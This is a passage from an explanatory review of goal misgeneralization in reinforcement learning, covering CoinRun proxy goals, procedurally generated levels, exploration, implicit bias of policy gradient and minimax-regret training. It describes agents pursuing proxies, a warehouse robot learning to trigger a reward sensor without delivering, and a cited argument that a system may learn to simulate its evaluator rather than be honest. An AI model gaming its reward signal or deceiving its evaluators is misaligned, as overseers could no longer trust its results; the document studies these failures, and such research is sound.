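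Unlike a classifier, an agent with the wrong goal can use its competence to overcome a long series of obstacles and reach a state that an incompetent agent would never have reached. Langosco and colleagues therefore think that wrong goals may be more dangerous than lost capabilities. This is a good reason to treat a wrong goal as a more serious failure than a wrong label, but not to think that wrong goals are less common. A robot needs the same persistence and skill to get around a blocked aisle to the depot whether its goal is the wrong one or the intended one.

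### Two proxies in one CoinRun agent

Further analysis of CoinRun gives the objection better support. Langosco and colleagues compared what the agent's critic had learned with what its actor had learned. They recorded the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

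If the actor had also learned to seek the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. When the wall was passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, but the agent kept going right. So the actor's proxy was moving right, even though the critic's was being at the wall.

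The actor and the critic learned from the same levels and shared the part of the network that processes the image. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases. Their different jobs may explain why. The critic predicts a number from a picture, which is close to what a classifier does, and in training a picture of the end wall meant a reward was about to arrive. The actor chooses moves, and moving right was a good choice in nearly every picture. It had no practice beyond the wall, because touching the coin ended the episode. PPO, the training method used here, uses the critic only to train the actor, so nothing makes the finished agent stay where the critic's estimates are highest.

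The easiest thing to learn apparently depends on whether a network is learning to predict or to act, even within one agent, which makes it hard to predict an agent's goal from what classifiers find easy. Classifier research might help to explain why the agent's critic learned to value a wall, but it is less useful for explaining the actor's habit of moving right, which isn't a feature of the picture. The evidence comes from a single game, however, and it doesn't make proxies look less likely, because neither the actor nor the critic learned to value the coin properly. Langosco and colleagues warn that a mismatch between actor and critic could give an agent the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right values.

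### When the best policy in training is the wrong one to keep

Agents may also need a different kind of generalization from classifiers. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so using the map is the best policy there. But if it can read only 90% of new maps, it would do better to peek in a new zoo. This can happen even if the new zoos don't differ systematically from the training zoos, because the robot has seen too few maps.

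In this example, training selects against the policy that works best later, because peeking loses reward in every training zoo. Underspecification is a milder problem, because training then selects neither for nor against the better rule.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea by turning image classification into a game with repeated guesses. The agent sees a picture from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images with ten possible labels. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0, while a wrong guess gives a reward of −1 and the agent must guess again for the same picture, up to 20 steps. They trained the agent with DQN on 10,000 pictures and filled its replay buffer in advance with every possible guess for every picture, so that poor exploration couldn't explain the result.

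On new pictures, the agent either got the label right at once or repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended. The team compared it with one that guessed at random after a first mistake, and with another that tried the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the two that changed their guess did better on new ones.

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.64 to a new picture being a shirt and 0.36 to it being a coat. With one guess, as in ordinary classification, it should say "shirt". With up to 20 guesses, an agent that always says "shirt" makes 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 mistakes on average. If it switches to "coat" after its first guess, it averages 0.36. An agent that can't remember its last guess should choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36. It will then say "shirt" about 57% of the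 time and make just under one mistake on average. Ghosh and colleagues derive this square-root rule and show that picking the most likely label is best if only the first guess counts.

Their general account uses the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard mathematical description of an environment with states, actions and rewards. After training, many MDPs may still be consistent with what the agent has experienced. Ghosh and colleagues imagine that each new episode draws one of these at random, according to how probable it is given the training data D, and doesn't tell the agent which. They call the result an *epistemic POMDP*, that is, a partially observed MDP in which the hidden part is what the agent doesn't know about its environment. If the real environment M comes from the assumed prior distribution, then a policy π has an expected return on test episodes of

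J_po(π) = E[J_M(π) | D].

Here J_M(π) is the return of the policy π in environment M, and J_po(π) is its return in the epistemic POMDP. The best policy for a new level is therefore the one with the highest average return across the environments that are still possible, and it may not be the best policy for any of them. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first and −2 in the second, another earns the reverse, and doing nothing earns 0 in both. An agent without memory should do nothing, because either action loses 0.5 on average, even though one of the actions would earn 1 in each environment.

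The team used this idea to build a method that trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalises them for diverging. On new levels, it beat PPO in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. In the maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO ended up doing worse on new mazes than a policy that moved at random. These results fit the theory, though four policies only roughly represent everything an agent might be uncertain about.

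A DQN agent that keeps guessing "shirt" has failed to learn from its mistake, which is a failure of capability rather than a wrong goal. So the result doesn't count against the claim that agents learn proxies. It does undermine the idea that the record of classifiers could reassure us about agents, because a classifier gets only one guess and so can never show this failure.

The same reasoning might apply to goals, since an agent can be uncertain about what earns reward as well as about how its environment works. A CoinRun agent that considered both the coin and the end of the level as possible sources of reward would have touched the coin on the way past, or gone back for it after reaching the end and finding that nothing happened. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory, and in training the episode had always ended when they reached the end of the level, so they would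 have gained no reward by learning what to do if it continued.

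## What training on many generated levels does and does not rule out

The robot zookeeper did badly in new zoos because it had seen too few maps. The obvious remedy is to train it in more zoos, much as one would give a classifier more photographs. This is easy to test in games where a program generates the levels, because the supply never runs out. Experiments on such games show that training on varied levels fixes this kind of failure. Whether it also keeps an agent from learning the wrong goal depends on what varies between levels.

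### How many levels an agent needs

A *procedurally generated environment* is a game or task in which a program builds each level from a random seed, a number that determines all of the level's random features. Researchers can therefore train an agent on one set of seeds and test it on others. The *generalization gap* is the agent's return on the training levels minus its return on the new ones.

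Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed CoinRun to measure this gap. Their generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the level's length and number of obstacles, then fills in the layout. It always puts the coin at the far right. The researchers trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, from which each agent saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps and then played new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for a simple three-layer network and a deeper one.

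| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both the simple network and the deeper one learned the training levels almost perfectly but failed a third of the new levels. This is ordinary overfitting, and training on more levels eliminated it. The number of levels needed depended on the network and the game. With 4,000 levels, the gap in success rate between training and new levels was less than 2 percentage points for the deeper network but still about 12 for the simple one. In a maze game, the deeper network (with memory added) had a gap of more than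 5 points even with 32,000 mazes, but none with 128,000.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the measurements to the 16 games of Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, using training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The team also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where they had to complete each level to reach the next. These agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but tests with the levels in shuffled order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

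These results are several years old, but the method is still standard. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the first 200 levels of each Procgen game for training and later ones for testing. Better training methods can partly make up for a shortage of levels. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports on a competition in which agents trained for only 8 million steps. On a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible score, the winning team scored 0.61 with 200 training levels per game and 0.77 with unlimited levels. The organisers' PPO baseline scored 0.20 and 0.37, so the winners did better with 200 levels than the baseline did with unlimited levels.

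Variety also helps more recent agents. *Agent-World* (2026) trains tool-using agents in up to 1,978 simulated environments. Their average score in four test domains rose from 18.4% without this training to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500 environments. *DeliveryGym* (2026), a simulated delivery job, fixes training at 2,400 runs. Expanding the pool of tasks within one city from 200 to 144,000 raised the agent's income by 47%, and increasing the number of training cities from one to eight raised it by 61%.

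### Why training return can rise as levels are added

A classifier's score on its own training set usually falls as the set grows, because there is more to fit. An agent's training score sometimes falls at first and then rises. Cobbe and colleagues saw this in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game than CoinRun with coins scattered over the level. The average training score was 14.0 with 100 levels, fell to 10.4 with 1,600, and then climbed to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The score on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9. In many of the games in the Procgen study, the training score also rose with the number of levels once the training set had passed a certain size.

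Both studies attribute this to an *implicit curriculum*, in which some levels happen to be easier than others and what the agent learns on them helps with the harder ones. For example, a warehouse robot moving at random reaches a depot three correct moves away about once in 64 attempts, but a depot ten moves away only about once in a million. A robot that trains only on the long route may never receive a reward, but one that also trains on short routes can learn to approach the hatch and then use that skill at the end of the long route. A classifier doesn't need this help, because even a difficult photograph comes with its label.

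There is some direct evidence that easier levels help agents learn harder ones. In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues picked one very hard level from each of eight games and trained agents on that level alone. After 200 million steps, the average return was still zero in all eight games. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) tests a series of six environments of increasing difficulty. Agents that started at the fourth environment or earlier succeeded every time in the sixth, while an agent that started at the fifth never did. However, those agents trained on the environments in order of difficulty, whereas CoinRun and Procgen agents encountered levels in random order.

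Easy levels can't be the whole explanation, because a set of 100 levels contains easy ones too. Cobbe and colleagues add that agents trained on more levels are more likely to learn skills that carry over from one training level to another. This suggests a reason for the dip in CoinRun-Platforms: 1,600 levels may be too many to memorise but too few to force the agent to learn general skills. Neither study tested this, for example by adding levels of a single difficulty. Part of the rise may also reflect faster learning rather than a better final result. The CoinRun-Platforms agents in the comparison trained for 2 billion steps, but with unlimited levels, scores took about 6 billion steps to level off at about 20.

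Training on more levels makes an agent more skilful, whatever its goal is. A CoinRun agent trained on 16,000 levels gets past nearly every obstacle, so if its goal is to reach the end of the level, it will reliably get there without collecting a coin that has been moved elsewhere.

### What a small gap can hide

The generalization gap can mislead even as a measure of skill. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and compared them with random play on the same levels. In Heist, where the player collects keys to reach a gem behind locks, agents trained for 8 million steps did no better than random play on new levels (a return of 2.88 against 3.15). Training for 25 million steps raised the return on training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but didn't improve the return on new levels. The gap widened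 because the agents had learned something about their training levels, so the smaller gap earlier in training was not a sign of better generalization.

The result also depends on how the agent chooses its actions in the test. In Miner, a digging game, agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities. The same agents scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, below the 1.17 scored by random play. Keshari suggests that they may have kept repeating a failing move, as Ghosh and colleagues' agent kept repeating a wrong guess, but did not establish the cause. Nine of eleven earlier Procgen codebases that tested agents on new levels left this choice to a default. Keshari used much less training than the original Procgen study, so these scores are weak evidence of how well PPO can do at its best.

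Comparing an agent with random play reveals when it has learned nothing useful, but would not reveal that the CoinRun agent has the wrong goal, because that agent easily beats random play as long as the coin is at the end of the level.

### The diversity hypothesis

Looking inside an agent's network might reveal more than its score does. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained an agent on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, until it failed about one level in 200. They then calculated how much each part of a hidden layer contributed to the critic's value estimate. Some parts responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To check this, they removed the network's buzzsaw feature. The agent then lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws instead of 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed.

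An agent trained on only 100 levels was much harder to understand. Its features responded to irrelevant background objects, and its value estimate rose smoothly through the level, as if it had memorised how long was left. The team therefore proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, that a network tends to develop features people can understand when, and only when, its training data is varied enough. The variety has to be of the same kind as the features. CoinRun varies where objects stand, and the team found interpretable features for objects. It varies little in its small visual patterns or its rules, and the features for those were obscure.

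The hypothesis was tested by training two agents on each of several sets of levels. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features made sense, and the table averages the results.

| Training levels | New levels solved | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

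The trend is clear, but the two researchers' ratings were noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. They could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and most of the evidence for it comes from one game.

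Even if the hypothesis is true, an agent whose network has a clear coin feature may not have the goal of reaching coins. Hilton and colleagues point out that every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The estimates would be much the same on every level, so training wouldn't favour either version.

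Comparing buzzsaws with coins shows how much it matters whether an object's position varies across training levels. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, their agent lost 32.2% of levels to them, so it had clearly relied on seeing them. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues took an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level, moved the coin elsewhere, and found that the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. An agent has to look for buzzsaws because their positions vary, but it can reach a coin that is always at the end without looking. The two studies used different agents and versions of the game, but the contrast is large.

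### Ten thousand levels with the coin on the right

Suppose a generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end of each level, and two agents train on 10,000 of its levels. One agent's goal is to reach the coin, and the other's is to reach the right-hand end. They are equally good at getting past obstacles, and each completes 98% of the levels.

When tested on new levels from the same generator, both agents again complete 98%, because the coin is at the end of these levels too. Both therefore have a generalization gap of zero. None of these levels is a distinguishing situation, because both goals lead to the same behaviour in all of them. The result would be the same with a million training or test levels.

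It would be different if the generator sometimes put the coin elsewhere. If it does so with probability p on each level, the chance that n training levels include no displaced coin is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each generated level independently has probability p of being an exception, where the shortcut and the intended goal call for different behavior, the chance that an agent meets no exceptions in n levels is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 levels but only about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 levels, so training on more levels makes it very likely that the agent will meet some exceptions. With p = 0, the agent will meet none however many levels it trains on.

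Even when exceptions exist, adding levels doesn't increase their share of training. With p = 0.001, about ten of the 10,000 levels have a displaced coin, and an agent that misses all ten loses only 0.1% of its possible reward. A test on fresh levels would hardly reveal the problem either, because the two agents' scores would differ by at most about 0.1 percentage points, less than the 0.16-point spread across Cobbe and colleagues' five runs of the deeper network with unlimited levels.

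The experiments support this reasoning. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels and concluded that this diversity "alone is insufficient" to prevent goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues used a pool of almost 100 million levels, a different training method and a network with memory. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, and when it was placed in the middle, their agent still ran to the end and typically ignored it.

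However, an agent can collect many displaced coins without having learned to pursue them. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin always on the right still collected it on 59.13% of levels where it could be elsewhere. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right did only 3.63 points worse, and the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards could account for the difference.

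When the level generator builds a correlation into every level, the analogy with classifiers is exact. Training a classifier on ten million photographs of cows in pastures doesn't favor using the cow over the grass, and testing it on more such photographs can't show which it uses. An agent can't separate the correlated features by acting either, because the generator always puts them together.

Designers of generated environments, unlike people who collect photographs, can read the program and list what it never varies. But they won't find every correlation this way. Hilton and colleagues suspect that some correlations in their agent's experience came from the level generator combined with the agent's behaviour.

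### Varying the layout and the reward separately

Existing experiments don't show how the two kinds of variety interact. Cobbe and colleagues changed the number of levels but kept the CoinRun coin at the end, while Langosco and colleagues changed the share of levels with a displaced coin but always used 100,000 levels. *DeliveryGym* varies tasks and cities separately, but its income figures measure how well the agent does the job, not which of several goals it learned.

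The experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* comes closest to testing both. Shah and colleagues used the same enormous pool of layouts and placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each level. The trained agent also went for coins placed anywhere else in the level. Shah and colleagues describe the variation in the coin's position as mild diversity, but they chose the position in steps of 10% of the level's length, which leaves three possible positions. If these were equally likely, the coin was short of the end on about two thirds of the training levels, a much larger share than the 2% that made a difference in Langosco and colleagues' experiment.

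A direct test would train CoinRun agents on every combination of, for example, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 layouts and a displaced coin on 0%, 1% or 10% of them. All the agents would train for the same number of steps. Each would then play three sets of fresh levels:

- levels with the coin at the end, to measure skill;
- levels with the coin elsewhere, to measure which goal the agent has learned;
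- the same levels with the coin invisible, to measure how often the agent hits it by accident.

Varied layouts do not seem to be enough to teach the right goal. The evidence so far suggests that agents trained without displaced coins would not collect more of them as the number of training layouts grew, apart from those they hit by accident.

The results with a few displaced coins are harder to predict. If the coin is displaced in one per cent of levels, an agent trained on 100 levels sees one exception, which it could memorise. An agent trained on 100,000 levels sees a thousand, and learning to go to the coin might be easier than memorising them all. Varied layouts would then help the agent learn the intended goal by making the exceptions harder to memorise. To separate this from the effect of having more exceptions, some runs would need to keep the number of displaced coins fixed while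 the number of layouts grew.

An agent that passed this test might still not have the intended goal, because moving the coin only rules out goals that depend on its position. CoinRun's coins also share a distinctive appearance, and Hilton and colleagues once saw their critic's estimate jump from 95% to 98% when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared beside a wall. An agent whose goal was to reach yellow shapes could collect every displaced coin in the test. To rule out that goal, the designers would have to think of it beforehand and add yellow objects that earn no reward.

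## Whether exploration reaches the situations that tell goals apart

If a level generator always puts the coin at the end, the agent will never see a coin anywhere else, however much it explores. Most environments allow more varied situations. The warehouse robot could reach the hatch with an empty tray on any run, or trigger the sensor without a parcel, and either event would distinguish goals that fit ordinary deliveries equally well. But the robot learns only from events that happen, so what it learns depends heavily on how far it strays from its route and what reward it finds there.

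### Three unusual moves in a row

Suppose the route to the hatch passes a narrow gap. If the robot turns into the gap and makes two more specific moves, it bumps into the back of the sensor and triggers it. All three moves lead away from the route, so a robot acting on its current estimates would never make them.

The robot takes a random action with probability ε. With four actions to choose from, it makes any particular off-route move with probability ε/4. If ε is 0.1, that is 0.025, and the chance of all three moves in a row is

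0.025³ ≈ 0.0000156,

or one in 64,000 each time the robot passes the gap. Lowering ε tenfold makes the event a thousand times rarer.

| Share of random actions (ε) | Chance per pass | Expected number in a million passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 64 | 15,625 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 64,000 | about 16 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 64 million | about 0.016 |

Designers often start training with a high ε and lower it as the agent improves. At the start, the robot moves at random and hardly ever reaches the gap, though from there it would easily find the back of the sensor. Later it reaches the gap on every run but goes straight past. Suppose a robot that already knows the route needs nine correct moves to reach the gap, then three moves off its usual route to reach the back of the sensor. Its chance of making all twelve without a detour is highest when ε is one third, and even then it succeeds in only about one run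 in 23,000.

In a fixed dataset, the share of exceptions stays the same as the classifier learns. If one cow photograph in 64,000 shows a beach, the classifier trains on that photograph again on every pass through the data. But the robot's exceptions become rarer as it improves. With policy gradient methods, this happens even if nobody lowers ε, because these methods usually explore by sampling from the policy's own probabilities, and training lowers the probability of moves that lead away from reward.

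A single visit may not teach the robot much either, because temporal-difference learning needs more visits to carry the value of firing the sensor back to the gap. But these figures assume that the robot explores blindly. A robot that kept track of which moves it had tried would find the sensor much sooner.

### The same discovery under two kinds of reward

The discovery can improve the robot's goal or spoil it, depending on the reward. If a clerk checks each delivery before the robot gets its reward, the reward depends on the actual outcome, and bumping the sensor earns nothing. But if the sensor alone determines the reward, bumping it earns as much as a delivery.

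| What happens during exploration | Reward follows the outcome | Reward follows the signal |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reaches the hatch with an empty tray, and the sensor stays silent | It earns 0, which counts against "go to the depot" | It earns 0, with the same effect |
| The robot fires the sensor without a parcel | It earns 0, which counts against "fire the sensor" | It earns 1, which teaches it to seek the signal |
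| Neither | All three goals still fit its experience | All three goals still fit its experience |

Whether more exploration is safer therefore depends on the reward. Operators who trust their reward have a reason to encourage exploration, but those who suspect a loophole would do better to fix the sensor first, because a robot that explores thoroughly will probably find the loophole and learn to use it.

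The bottom row shows that keeping the robot away from the loophole doesn't make it safe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise argues that a system trained on someone's evaluations of its answers may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation was correct.

### Exploring more to do better elsewhere

Experiments provide evidence that exploration helps agents in new conditions. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) argue in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn things in one environment that it doesn't need there but will need in another.

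Their simplest experiment uses a grid of 5 by 5 squares. In training, the agent starts in one corner and has to reach the next corner along the same edge. It gets +2 for arriving and −0.04 for every other step. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The team compared two ways of exploring, with the same learning method and a table that holds a value for each action in each square. One agent took random actions with probability ε. The other always took the action with the highest value of

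Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated return, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in square s, t is the number of steps so far, and c sets the weight of the bonus. Actions that the agent has rarely tried get a large bonus, which shrinks as it tries them.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten settings for each method, running each setting 100 times for 1,000 episodes, and compared the settings that did best in the test. Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the agent with the bonus reliably took a shortest route. The agent with random actions did worse, and its results varied widely between runs, presumably because it had spent most of its training along one edge.

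The agent failed because it didn't know what to do in squares it had seldom visited. This failure isn't a shortcut, because a lookup table has no features to rely on. The experiment shows that exploration can fill gaps in an agent's knowledge, but not that it can correct the agent's goal.

Counting visits doesn't work in games with images, where almost every screen is new. For these, Jiang and colleagues trained several value estimates that share the part of the network that processes the image but start from different random weights and learn from different batches of data. If the estimates disagree about an action, the agent probably lacks experience of it, so their method adds a bonus for disagreement. It also runs several copies of the agent, some exploring more than others, so that the data stays varied after the agent plays well.

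The method has to distinguish uncertainty that more play would reduce from uncertainty that it would not. Two Procgen levels can show the same screen and continue differently, so an agent can't predict exactly what that screen is worth. An agent that sought out both kinds of uncertainty would keep going back to such screens. Each estimate is therefore a range of possible returns, and the bonus depends only on how much these ranges differ between estimates.

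After 25 million steps on Procgen, this method had a median test score almost three times that of QR-DQN, a standard method of the same type. Its mean score was about the same as that of IDAAC, a leading method based on PPO. Test scores were much lower when the bonus included the irreducible uncertainty. Repeating a random action for several steps, which takes an agent further off its route than single random moves, helped only slightly.

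These scores can't show how much of the improvement came from visiting unusual situations. Better exploration also helps an agent learn its training levels faster, as Jiang and colleagues point out, and that alone would raise the test score. The researchers also didn't test whether their agents had learned the wrong goals.

### When exploration doesn't help

*Explore-Go*, which makes agents wander before each episode, had less encouraging results on Procgen. A separate agent first moved the character for up to 200 steps, looking for unfamiliar screens and ignoring the game's reward. The main agent then took over and began to learn. This made no clear difference to test scores on 11 of the 16 games. It may have raised them on three (Bigfish, Plunder and Starpilot) and slightly lowered them on two (Chaser and Ninja).

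In all three games that may have improved, other objects move by themselves, so the situation changes even if the player hardly moves. This suggests that the exploring agent wasn't very good at exploring. It also used up steps from which the main agent learned nothing. We can therefore conclude little about what thorough exploration would have achieved, but the results do show that it is hard to produce by adding a standard exploration method to an ordinary game.

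Weltevrede and colleagues later found that exploring more can give worse results. They used Four Rooms, a grid in which an agent has to find its way through doorways to a goal, with 200 layouts for training and 200 for testing. The environment is small enough to calculate the true value of every action. They compared their method with DQN agents that kept exploring throughout training. Those agents tried more of the possible combinations of state and action, but did worse on new layouts and had less accurate value estimates.

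The likely reason is that DQN relies on its own estimate of the next state's value. If an agent makes two unusual moves in a row, it never finds out what would have happened if it had acted sensibly after the first, so its estimate for the first move rests on a guess. In Explore-Go, the main agent starts in the unusual state and tries to reach the goal from there, so it sees the results of its own policy. Weltevrede and colleagues say that their experiments don't fully isolate this explanation.

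So the warehouse robot needs more than an occasional arrival at the hatch with an empty tray. Getting zero reward there is a sign that something is wrong, but to learn the intended goal, the robot must also discover that going back for a parcel brings a reward. It has a good chance of learning this if it regularly starts at the hatch with an empty tray and tries to get a reward, but it may never learn it if it wanders off at random from there.

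### What policy gradient learns about places it has not been

Experiments with neural networks rarely show exactly why an agent behaves as it does in unfamiliar situations. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem simple enough to allow proofs. *Implicit bias* is inductive bias that comes from the training method without anyone designing it.

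Imagine a puck on a table with a target in the middle. The puck's state x consists of its distance east and its distance north of the target. At each step, a controller gives it a push u, and the new state is

x′ = Ax + Bu, with u = Kx.

The matrix A describes how the puck moves by itself, and B describes how it responds to a push. Training changes only K, which determines the push for each state and starts at zero. The loss for a run is the sum of the squared distances from the target over all steps. The loss doesn't penalize pushes, and they can go in any direction, so a perfect controller brings the puck to the target in one step, which means (A + BK)x = 0.

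If every training run starts with the puck due east of the target, the training cost doesn't determine what the controller should do when the puck is north of the target. This is a pure case of underspecification, because infinitely many controllers perform perfectly in training but respond differently to a puck in the north.

Razin and colleagues prove that policy gradient can't teach the controller anything about directions that the puck never visits. Each update to K is a combination of the states that the puck passed through. K starts at zero, so the push stays zero for any state at right angles to all of those. Suppose the puck moves only when pushed and starts in the east. It then never leaves the east–west line during training, and the finished controller handles that line perfectly but doesn't push a puck in the north.

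Now suppose that the puck, if left alone, jumps from one unit east to one unit north and back again at every step. Training still starts every run in the east. On the first run, K is zero, so the puck jumps back and forth for ten steps. With the learning rate that Razin and colleagues use, one update after this run produces a controller that cancels an eastward displacement completely and a northward displacement by five sixths. Training then has nothing left to improve, because the puck now goes from its starting point straight to the target. Everything that the controller learned about the north came from one clumsy run. For such a system with D dimensions and H steps per run, the remaining error in the unseen directions is at most

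4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

of the error of a controller that ignores those directions. In the example, that is 4/144, or about 3%.

The result differs from a well-known one about supervised learning. When gradient descent starts from zero and fits a linear predictor to too little data to determine a unique solution, it finds the solution with the smallest weights (the *minimum norm*). The controller that ignores the north has the smallest weights of all those that are perfect in training, but policy gradient doesn't find it. Razin and colleagues conclude that results about supervised learning may not apply to control.

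The difference between training by reward and training on labels depends partly on what counts as the data. If we fitted the smallest weights that give the correct push in every state the puck visited, instead of only at its starting point, the controller would cancel the northward displacement completely. Policy gradient ends up between the predictions from these two datasets. This is still a counterexample to the strongest version of premise 3, the claim that both kinds of training always favor the same solutions.

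The proof also has a narrow scope. The training method calculates its gradients from the known equations of the system and takes no random actions, so "exploration" here means only where the puck goes during training. For systems chosen at random, the theorem guarantees some improvement in unseen directions after the first update, but only with a very small learning rate. Experiments suggest the effect is more general. A simulated pendulum and quadcopter, each controlled by a neural network, fell at the start of training, when the controllers did almost nothing. The trained controllers coped almost perfectly with starting positions lower than any starting position used in training.

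All these controllers have the same target throughout, so the theorem is about skill rather than goals. But it suggests a limit on correcting goals through training. If a situation that tells two goals apart has nothing in common with any situation the agent has visited, training won't shape the agent's response to it. A linear controller does nothing in that situation, while a neural network would act in some way the theorem doesn't cover.

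### Why rare corrections hardly count

Even if an agent does reach distinguishing situations, they may be too rare to matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put this in a theorem about levels. Say a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1. In the other levels, any policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere therefore loses reward only in the distinguishing levels, and

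average loss ≤ α × largest loss in any level ≤ α.

Training never finds a perfect policy. If it stops within some tolerance of the best possible return, and α is no larger than that tolerance, the resulting policy may pursue the proxy.

For example, suppose that one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing and that training gets within 0.01 of the best return. Pursuing the proxy lowers the average training return by at most 0.001, a tenth of that shortfall. If the agent then moves to an environment where 90% of levels are distinguishing and the proxy lowers the return by 0.8 in each, it loses 0.72 on average. The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it will, because it makes no assumption about which of the nearly optimal policies training produces.

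In the theorem, the designer's level generator sets the share of distinguishing levels, whereas in the warehouse that share depends on the robot's own exploration. If bumping the sensor is the only experience that tells the goals apart, a robot with ε = 0.1 bumps it on about 0.0016% of its passes, so even a large penalty for bumping would barely change its average reward.

To remedy this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose looking for levels where the agent does badly. The *regret* of a policy in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary (a program that chooses the levels) picks levels to maximize the regret, while the agent learns to minimize it. An agent that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner will have low regret in mazes with the cheese in the corner and high regret in all others, so the adversary will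 choose more mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

They prove that a policy within a given tolerance of the best result in this contest is also within that tolerance of the best return on any mixture of the levels. When the agent can see which level it is in, this follows because a policy that plays every level perfectly has zero regret everywhere. Coming within 0.01 of the best result therefore means having an average regret of at most 0.01, whatever levels the adversary picks. In the example above, the agent would lose at most 0.01 after the move instead of 0.72.

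Real adversaries are less thorough. The team tested the idea with a simulated mouse in three grid games, varying the share of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on random levels, the mouse pursued the proxy in Cheese in the Corner and a version of Keys and Chests until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third game, where the cheese usually lies on a dish and the proxy is to reach the dish, about 1% was enough to stop the mouse from pursuing the proxy. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

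All the regret-based methods prevented the failure in Cheese in the Corner when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced, ACCEL, keeps levels with high regret and makes edited copies of them. With exact regret calculations, it prevented the failure in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, including one in 100,000. But calculating regret exactly required a program that solved each level for the true goal. Without that program, ACCEL estimated the best possible return from the highest return so far, and it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, so the mouse seldom achieved a high return by chance, and ACCEL underestimated the regret.

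An adversary that can only replay levels also has to come across a level that tells the goals apart first. When the training distribution contained no such levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them.

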